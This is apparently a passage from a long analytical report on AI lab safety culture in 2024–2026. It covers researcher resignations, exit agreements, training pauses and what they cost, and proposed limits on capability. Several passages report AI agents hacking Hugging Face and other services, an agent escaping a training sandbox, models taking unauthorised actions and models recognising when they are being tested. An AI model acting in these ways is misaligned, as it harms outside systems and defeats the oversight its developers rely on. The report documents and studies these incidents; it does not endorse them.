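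Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that safety work had to keep increasing to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted to put more effort into testing models under development and less into theories about future ones. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, suggested that moving the researchers into OpenAI's wider research department might help, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt it. Researchers who work alongside the people training a model can influence it sooner, but they lose a manager whose only job is to defend safety research.

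Others had left earlier that year. William Saunders, the engineer who had complained of rushed safety work, resigned in February. Saunders (2024) told a Senate committee he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at the company, quit in April after gradually losing trust in its leaders.

John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, left for Anthropic in August. He said he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on research, and he denied that OpenAI had failed to support such work.

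Miles Brundage left in October. He had advised OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he explained that he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, and that he had already given the company most of the advice he had to give. He thought no frontier developer was ready for AGI, but he also thought OpenAI's leaders would probably agree, and he still encouraged people to work there.

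When Miles Brundage left OpenAI, the company split up his AGI Readiness team among other departments. Obsolete's *End of an Era* treated his exit as another sign that the old OpenAI was dead, a much darker conclusion than his own. But the team's breakup did lead a colleague who had worked on frontier policy to leave soon afterwards, because she no longer saw a place at OpenAI to continue that work.

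### The departures of 2026

Two researchers resigned in the same week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, left on 9 February and planned to study poetry. In a letter quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He said staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, and that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one.

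Sharma didn't say where the pressure came from, so readers supplied their own explanations. *Resignation of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and the Future of AI Safety* (Kara, 2026) treats his exit as a sign that governments' military demands were overriding companies' safeguards. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War makes this believable. But Sharma's words fit a commercial explanation equally well, and his resignation is weak evidence for either.

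Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay for the New York Times, she warned that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to manipulate people who had confided in the chatbot. Her complaint is about money, but it concerns harm to consumers and has little to do with how carefully OpenAI tests for catastrophic risks.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September got far more attention. Coxon had not worked on safety. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic making models more capable through pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of racing to build AI that improves itself. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed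 they had to build such AI first because nobody else would act responsibly.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. His resignation therefore reflects a well-placed employee's prediction about Anthropic. He did not report that the company had already dropped any safeguard.

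Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic about two weeks before Coxon but did not explain the decision publicly until November. Zarkesh was not on the safety staff either, but had researched how AI can learn to use computers and later led an internal research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, Zarkesh (2026) describes how the belief that Anthropic is more responsible than its rivals becomes an altruistic reason to hurry. Zarkesh says the motive to think badly of competitors is personal as well as institutional, because a kinder view would make employees less comfortable with their own work.

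Zarkesh writes that some policies gave way to competition, and the letter gives two examples. One is Anthropic's promise to pause, which it dropped in February. The other is its decision to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement under which it does not store a business customer's data. Anthropic then reversed that decision. Stored records make misuse easier to find, so if Zarkesh is right about the motive, Anthropic gave up a safety benefit to keep customers.

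In the letter, Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including opening itself to outside evaluators and delaying work on its next model. The letter partly records doubts that grew during three months of conversations after Zarkesh left. It is a better guide to how people inside Anthropic reason than to any particular decision.

### What the reasons have in common

The table sorts ten departures by the reasons people gave. "Competition" covers pressure to sell products as well as the race with other developers, and "dispute" covers disagreements over particular decisions or distrust of particular leaders.

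| Person and employer | Left | Role | Stated reason | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders, OpenAI | February 2024 | Engineer | Rushed safety work; lost faith in the company's decisions | Dispute, competition |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | April 2024 | Governance researcher | Lost trust in leaders | Dispute |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | May 2024 | Chief scientist | No complaint; a new project | Personal |
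| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Head of alignment | Products ahead of safety; too little computing power | Competition, dispute |
| John Schulman, OpenAI | August 2024 | Co-founder and researcher | Wanted hands-on alignment research | Personal |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | October 2024 | Adviser on AGI readiness | Freedom to publish; independence | Personal |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | Head of safeguards research | Unspecified pressures; a world in peril | General fear, personal |
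| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | February 2026 | Researcher | Advertising in ChatGPT | Competition, dispute |
| Shaya Zarkesh, Anthropic | August 2026 | Head of a research infrastructure team | Doubted that Anthropic made the world better | Competition |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | Pretraining researcher | A race towards AI that could kill everyone | Competition, general fear |

Half of the ten mentioned competition in some form, but they meant different things by it. Saunders and Leike complained about launch dates and products, which is the commercial pressure in the original prediction. Coxon and Zarkesh mostly described people who hurry because they distrust their rivals, a motive that doesn't depend on sales.

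Only Leike, Saunders and Zarkesh pointed to something that a company had done less carefully. A departure without such detail is hard to use as evidence, because people can leave when nothing about the company has changed. Many researchers already feared AI before the present race. In a 2022 survey, the typical machine learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. Someone who held that view in 2022 might quit in 2026 only because powerful AI seems closer.

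A person can also leave because the danger has grown while the company's precautions have stayed the same. Coxon told Axios that models recognising when they are being tested had gone from science fiction to "a daily fact of working with these AIs".

Distrust of leaders is a separate reason for leaving, because better managers could fix it without any change in the market. One former OpenAI employee wrote in an online discussion that untrustworthy leadership had been a significant factor in leaving, and that bad safety policies had not.

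### How unusual were the exits?

Researchers often change jobs, so a list of departures is hard to interpret without a comparison. The best figure comes from Kokotajlo, who said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that the company had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and that about 16 remained by late August 2024. Roughly 14 people, or 47% of the group, had left in about eight months.

OpenAI doesn't publish turnover figures for its other researchers, so any comparison with normal turnover relies on a guess. If 20% of researchers left in a normal year, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months. At 40% a year, it would lose about nine. Fourteen is higher than both estimates, so ordinary turnover probably can't explain all the departures.

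Protest may not explain the whole difference. Kokotajlo, a critic who had himself left, gave approximate figures and told Goldman that he could not speak to everyone's motives. Goldman's list of departures includes Schulman, who had denied that OpenAI neglected alignment. People on a small team also follow one another out, particularly when their managers leave.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Bob McGrew, a research executive, also announced their departures in September 2024. Kahn's sources said that McGrew had told the Superalignment team its requests for extra chips were refused, and that Murati had helped make those decisions. Brundage said that six years was a long stay by OpenAI's standards.

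A drop in one team's headcount also doesn't measure how much safety work a company does. Kokotajlo said that some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work, and other staff worked on the safety of existing models. OpenAI formed a board safety committee in May 2024 and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who studies AI security, to the board in August. But safety work on existing models, such as keeping a chatbot from writing malware, does not replace research on how to control much more powerful systems.

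The base rate at Anthropic suggests the opposite, since the three departures in the table are a tiny fraction of its more than 5,000 employees. Zarkesh writes that few people leave and that the company has recently moved a substantial number of researchers from improving AI's abilities to working on safety. Anthropic may well have more people working on safety than ever, even though some of its former staff now doubt that it should be racing at all.

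#### Where they went

After leaving OpenAI, Leike and Schulman joined a competitor, Anthropic, as did Todor Markov, another of the researchers on Goldman's list. Fortune (2025) reported that Markov, in a court declaration, accused Altman of lying to employees. Sutskever started his own AI company, and Brundage planned to work at a nonprofit.

These moves from OpenAI to Anthropic suggest that general fear of AI was not the main reason people left, since someone who thinks nobody should build it would be unlikely to join another frontier developer. They also weaken the case that competition was the reason. Anthropic was in the same race, so its recruits must have thought it handled the pressure better or that OpenAI's problem was its leaders. Coxon made the same move because he considered Anthropic more cautious. After four months there, he left the industry, convinced that no company could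 develop superhuman AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

A safety researcher's move from one developer to another can raise the overall risk of an accident, even though the researcher stays in the field. In an invented case, two developers each employ 20 safety researchers. Each developer would have a 40% chance of a serious accident with no safety researchers, and every ten researchers halve that chance. Each therefore has a 10% chance, and if the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 19%. If ten researchers move from one company to the other, the chances become 20% and 5%, and the chance of at least one accident rises to 24%. The total amount of safety work is the same, but the ten researchers reduced the risk more at the company they left than they do at the one they joined.

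### Who speaks and who keeps quiet

Reporters cover dramatic exits and ignore people who stay or take another job without comment. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios called him a whistleblower, though he had exposed no hidden wrongdoing. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) presented the February resignations as a single story about researchers who built guardrails, which makes the resignations look more alike than they were.

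Contracts and money, by contrast, discourage departing staff from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, found that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, likely worth millions of dollars. The language had been standard since 2019, and some people got only seven days to sign, according to Business Insider. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

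Altman said that he had not known about the threat to people's equity and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the agreements. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the release excluded agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* says that the terms had silenced hundreds of people and that few had publicly confirmed their release. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some exit agreements, apparently without threatening anyone's vested shares, and later removed the terms.

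A threat works even if the company never carries it out. An employee deciding in 2023 whether to speak could not have known that OpenAI would back down.

Unvested shares discourage people from leaving. Anthropic's employees receive none of their shares in their first six months, and Coxon resigned two months before he would have received any. He gave up money to leave, which makes him more believable. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI as well. Most of his colleagues would have given up more by leaving, given how much their shares were worth by the autumn of 2026.

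Together, the two biases lead news coverage to exaggerate the share of a company's departures that are protests and understate the number of people protesting. Suppose 100 people leave a company, 20 of them over safety. Five of those 20 speak out and get press coverage, and the press also covers one person who left for another reason. The public sees six departures and concludes that 83% were over safety, when the true share was 20%. It doesn't hear from the other 15 people who left over safety.

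In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight and that staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, to let staff report dangers anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

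TechRepublic reported that all of the current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously. Their anonymity is good evidence that they expected to suffer consequences if they were named. The letter is weaker evidence about caution, because the signatories asked for the right to report problems but did not describe any they had found.

### When people agree and stay

People who kept their jobs also agreed with Coxon. The motives that someone who has quit may have, such as anger or a need to justify the decision, do not explain their agreement. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. According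 to Common Dreams, he later added that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, was more explicit about the cause. In posts he described as personal, he wrote that developers keep building AI systems because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems.

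Among thousands of employees, a few will hold extreme views, and they are the most likely to resign in public. Hubinger and Marks are harder to dismiss as outliers because they hold senior positions that give them a close view of the problem. However, they chose to post, and colleagues who disagreed may have kept quiet. Their job is to work on alignment, which gives them a reason to believe that it is important and unsolved. Since they stayed at Anthropic, they presumably think that working there does more good than leaving, which is the reasoning Zarkesh came to distrust.

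Their statements are better evidence than any resignation that insiders feel race pressure, but they don't establish that Anthropic had become less careful. Hubinger's complaint that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence would apply equally to a company with no competitors.

Staff opinion can also favour speed. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that the company's commercial prospects were expected to make their equity worth millions of dollars. Many of them surely also liked Altman or wanted to save the company. But a statement that protects an employee's wealth is weaker evidence about safety than one that puts that wealth at risk.

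At the end of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes the letter as a call to control the pace of AI. Nolan later counted more than 1,300 signatories, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The first 1,100 would equal only about a fifth of Anthropic's staff alone, so the letter isn't evidence of what most people in the industry think.

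The letter shows that the concern reaches far beyond people who resign, and that speaking had become easier since 2024, when OpenAI's staff hid their names. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, and an employee takes little risk by signing a letter that the chief executive has also signed. The request was also fairly safe for the companies, because a slowdown organised by governments would apply to their rivals too. The signatories could ask for a way out of the race without accusing their own employers of having cut any tests.

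## Does the restraint shown in 2026 count against the prediction?

The restraint counts against the simplest version of the prediction, in which a developer in a close race never gives up time for safety. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their most important training for weeks without waiting for the other to agree. But most of these pauses followed accidents, and several probably did little to set the companies back. Both companies also proposed much larger slowdowns than they carried out, usually on condition that their rivals slowed down too.

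### What developers held back

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The agents took more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's duties as a nonprofit. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents also hacked four other services.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by immediately ceasing to run frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

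OpenAI then became concerned about Astra, a model that was not involved in the break-in. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The company paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security rules.

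OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). By then it had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning, with stronger protections described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

Later in September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a sealed environment meant to contain it. On 23 October the company said it had resumed, this time with no internet access for frontier training (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). The pause therefore lasted at most about seven weeks.

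Anthropic also slowed down over the summer but took longer to tell the public. In mid-August it argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. OpenAI announced its own pauses a few days later, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as something of a role reversal for the two companies.

On 1 September Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some work after its models took unauthorised actions. It had stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet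 set security goals before returning to its old work.

At the end of November, Amodei announced three further steps. Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

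| Developer and date | What it held back | How long | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI, August | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Break-in and Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI, August | Parts of Astra's development and release | Released 27 days after the warning | Astra's hacking ability |
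| Anthropic, summer | Riskier training, outside hacking tests, new product features | Several weeks for the training | Its own incidents |
| OpenAI, September–October | Training and testing of its most capable models | At most about seven weeks | Sandbox escape |
| Anthropic, November | Next pretraining run | At least six weeks | No incident |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until filters improve | Risk of misuse |
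| Anthropic, November | Use of each new model in capabilities research | 14 days | An experiment |

The table omits the staged release of GPT-5.6 because the government requested the staging. As far as is publicly known, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not confirmed any comparable pause.

#### How this differs from earlier delays

Developers had held back products before. In 2024 OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, a tool that imitates a person's voice from a 15-second sample, but did not release it widely. In July 2025 Altman postponed the open model gpt-oss for more safety tests, and OpenAI released it in August. Other delays were not clearly related to safety. Anthropic had planned to release Opus 3.5 in 2024, but in November of that year Amodei said only that it would come out at some point, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*.

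OpenAI faced a similar warning in June 2025, when its models approached the framework's "High" level for biology. It responded with stronger safeguards and more testing, but did not announce a pause in training. In 2026 it did stop training. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model's development specifically because of its hacking ability.

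Stopping training is a bigger sacrifice than delaying a release, because a company can keep improving a model while its release is delayed. By this measure, caution rose in absolute terms in 2026. It is less clear whether it rose relative to the danger, since no earlier model had broken into another company's systems in this way.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In November it said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It gave no figure for either cost. OpenAI had a reason to exaggerate, since it was asking its rivals to accept shared limits, but a rough calculation suggests that the cost was real.

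If the September pause lasted three weeks, it and the summer pause total five weeks. At METR's latest doubling time of 110 days, the time horizon of leading models grows by about a quarter in five weeks. OpenAI's lead over xAI and Anthropic in August 2025 was about six weeks, so five weeks without progress could have erased most of a lead of that size. The actual loss was smaller because OpenAI continued with smaller training runs.

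The cost in dollars looks modest. OpenAI's sales were running at about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025. At that year's growth rate, about 10% a month, they would have reached $45 billion a year by August 2026. If Astra came out 27 days late and delayed all of that growth by 27 days, OpenAI would lose roughly $150 million to $350 million in revenue for each month the lag lasted.

The monitoring OpenAI added may cost more in the long run than a pause, which ends after a few weeks, because the expense continues for as long as the company monitors its models. OpenAI estimated that the new system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so every $1 billion of monitored work needs about another $200 million for monitoring.

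OpenAI was also short of computing power when it was considering a longer slowdown. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause with staff at about the time the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because Astra was using so much capacity. Chips that are not training a model can often serve customers, so pausing training during a shortage may bring in extra sales. OpenAI has not said whether it moved chips from training to serving customers. But the shortage makes the monitoring a larger sacrifice, because monitors use chips that could serve paying customers.

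Anthropic's costs are easier to estimate because it has published more of its accounts. Moving 150 engineers for six weeks would cost about $17 million if each cost the company $1 million a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned that much in a little over two hours. The pause in new features presumably cost more, but there are no figures for it.

The six-week training delay could be much more expensive. Setting back all of Anthropic's growth by one month would cost about $0.8 billion in revenue a month, so a six-week setback would cost about $1.1 billion a month. The loss would begin only when the model would have gone on sale without the delay, and Anthropic might have caught up by then.

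Few chips need to stand idle in the meantime. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of that size costs about $140 million. Anthropic owes about 500 times as much, $69.8 billion, for computing and other commitments in the year after September 2026. The next model may need a larger run, but the main loss from the delay is still time.

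The pause on general release is open-ended. If it lasted three months and Anthropic's sales stopped growing, the company would lose about $5 billion. That is a generous upper limit, because the company is still gaining customers with its existing models. The 14-day wait doesn't directly affect sales, but it leaves Anthropic's researchers working with models whose time horizon is about 8% shorter than it would otherwise be.

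| Step | Rough cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's delay | $0.15–0.35 billion a month while the lag lasts | 27 days late |
| OpenAI's monitoring | $0.2 billion per $1 billion of monitored computing | OpenAI's own 20% estimate |
| Anthropic's reassigned engineers | $0.02 billion | Six weeks at $1 million a year each |
| Anthropic's training delay | $0.1–1.1 billion a month while the lag lasts | A setback of between three days and six weeks |
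| Anthropic's release pause | At most $5 billion | Three months with no growth |

None of these sums threatens either company, but they are large enough that a company concerned only with the next quarter's sales would have avoided most of them.

### Six weeks of delay, two or three days of safety

The low end of the range for Anthropic's training delay comes from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group modelled the delay and forecast that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

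An example with invented numbers shows how a six-week delay can postpone a dangerous system by only a few days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its staff can prepare a better run, so assume that this recovers all but one week. If Anthropic has a 40% chance of being the first to build a dangerous system, and a rival otherwise builds one on the same date as before, the average postponement is at most 40% of a week, or 2.8 days.

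By this forecast, the delay seems to do almost nothing to slow AI, but its stated purpose was to improve security and alignment before training a more powerful model. Six weeks spent fixing security flaws in a sandbox could prevent an accident even if the model arrived only a few days later. The forecast estimates when dangerous abilities will arrive, but not how much safer the model will be when they do.

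If the forecast is right, Anthropic also deserves less credit for its sacrifice. A company that loses only three days to its rivals gives up about $0.1 billion a month. Defenders of the delay can't easily claim both that Anthropic lost six weeks of its lead and that it used the time well, because some of that work would speed up the next model.

### Proposals that depend on others

The companies' proposals went further than their actions. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic supported a pause, but only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions, and it didn't pause then. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the employees' letter in July, and announced training pauses only after their models had caused trouble.

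In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been helping to build better AI, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which made him worry that a more capable group of agents with the same faults might, within 6 to 12 months, take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

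Only one of the three steps in his plan bound Anthropic, which promised to host embedded evaluators. The other two, coordination among companies in democracies and then among governments worldwide, depended on others. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that slowing down alone would sacrifice it. This is the collective action problem that pessimists described before 2023.

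Amodei wrote in his November essay that "commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is very real". He also claimed that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its decisions forced by outside pressure in ways that are hard to see.

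The essay proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government power to hold back risky training. The speed limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Anthropic's 14-day wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long. Amodei calls the November steps voluntary and hopes to "formalize" them over time, so for now Anthropic can drop them.

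#### OpenAI's limits and the trouble with measuring them

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar call in September. He wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers agreed on shared safety standards. But he also thought the need for defences against dangerous AI was the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI did not fully resolve this tension.

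On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

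They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Training produces a number called the loss, *L*, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Perplexity is then

*P* = e*ᴸ*

A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which is the uncertainty of choosing among 7.4 equally likely options. If the loss falls to 1.9, perplexity falls to about 6.7. Lower perplexity is better, so under the rule a developer would not be allowed to go below a certain value until its monitoring was good enough.

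Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but saw three drawbacks. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it measures only the raw model, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. Companies could also game it. Finally, a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models can learn to cheat for rewards. A developer could stop exactly at the limit and then spend ten times as much on reinforcement learning, which would make the model much more capable without breaking the rule.

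This exchange was itself a small act of restraint, since developers usually keep their loss figures secret. It may also build some of the trust that Askell and colleagues thought cooperation needs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three other things to track: how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee its actions, and how companies divide their computing power. These would be harder to manipulate than a single number, though outsiders would need access to check them.

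#### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term refers to companies shaping rules to suit themselves, often by making it hard for smaller rivals to compete. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) raises a related suspicion about the timing of Anthropic's June call for a pause, which came only days after the company had reportedly filed to sell shares.

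The charge has some merit. If complying with a safety law costs $20 million a year, that is 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue but 10% of the revenue of a start-up with $200 million in sales. A slowdown that applied to everyone would also preserve the current ranking, which benefits whoever is ahead.

But some of Amodei's requests would be strange for a company seeking regulatory capture, which would usually ask for one national rule and a shield against lawsuits. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal government's, and he wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obey the new rules. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of Anthropic, strongly agrees with both. Lawmakers could also exempt small developers, as California did.

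The charge is even weaker when applied to what the companies did. Delaying its own model does not protect Anthropic from start-ups. The delay might make its requests to Congress more credible, but it could have made those requests without delaying.

### Why they held back

OpenAI's pauses fit the view that accidents can outweigh commercial pressure, since two of them followed escapes by its own agents. OpenAI stressed that its measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and Astra's test results gave it a separate reason for them. But it had not made its training environments this secure before the breach, even though it was already planning to build more capable models.

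Optimists about gradual progress expected developers to learn caution from warning shots like these. Fortune (2026) quoted Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who welcomed the pauses but wanted the next one to come before any loss of control.

The restraint may not have lasted long enough. OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, and within about five weeks it paused again because another agent had escaped. The second escape shows that the first round of fixes was incomplete, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI resumed too early, because the two escapes may have had different causes. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts lasted would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment internally.

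An accident can also make caution profitable. In the invented example of a firm deciding whether to test for another month, the testing was worth $400 million. If, after an accident, the firm believes the month would lower the risk five times as much, testing becomes worth $2 billion, slightly more than the $1.99 billion it would lose in the worst case from falling behind. The firm then waits, although it still seeks profit and the race is as intense as before.

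The companies had other commercial reasons to slow down. Freedman thought more researchers would leave OpenAI if there were no pause. Altman said focusing on safety would be worth the cost to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Restraint for these reasons still makes AI safer, but it doesn't show that a company will hold back when caution is bad for business.

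Anthropic's November delay is different because no accident prompted it. It would be the best evidence against the prediction if Anthropic were in a close race, but the company may be well ahead, and a company with a better model in reserve can delay the next one more easily. Anthropic's loss figures include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the last of them scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

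If Anthropic is far ahead, the race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts its delay. But OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November, so having one doesn't prove that Anthropic leads. Having a good model in reserve doesn't make restraint free either, because Anthropic is also holding back new models from general sale.

OpenAI's September pause is harder to fit into the race model. OpenAI probably had no comfortable lead at the time, and under the model a developer that is level or slightly behind should take more risk to catch up. But OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models without any promise from Anthropic to do the same. It did so because of the accident, a kind of event the model does not include.

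A delay out of caution by a developer that was behind, had suffered no accident and had plenty of chips would be much stronger evidence against the prediction. None of the cases from 2026 meets all three conditions. The longest confirmed pauses are about as long as developers' leads over one another in 2025, so no company has yet shown that it would accept falling several months behind.

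## Can commercial competition be shown to be the cause?

The evidence published so far cannot show that commercial competition was the cause. Competition probably had some effect, since several companies have named it as a reason for changing their rules, but nobody has measured the effect or separated it from other causes that grew over the same years. Researchers have come much closer to doing this in structural biology, aviation and drug regulation, and they could use similar methods on AI developers if they had the data.

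### One history and a few witnesses

Because the race has happened only once, we can't observe how long OpenAI would have tested GPT-4o in 2024 without competition from Anthropic and Google. We also can't compare it with a world where AI took off suddenly, so even proof that a rival's launch shortened a test would not show that *gradual* progress made developers less careful.

Revenue, investment, model ability, public attention and governments' interest in AI are all suspected causes, and all grew between 2023 and 2026. If testing got shorter over those years, the change correlates with all five, and four yearly data points can't show which one mattered. Carelessness may also increase competition, because a developer that tests less can release sooner, which puts more pressure on the others.

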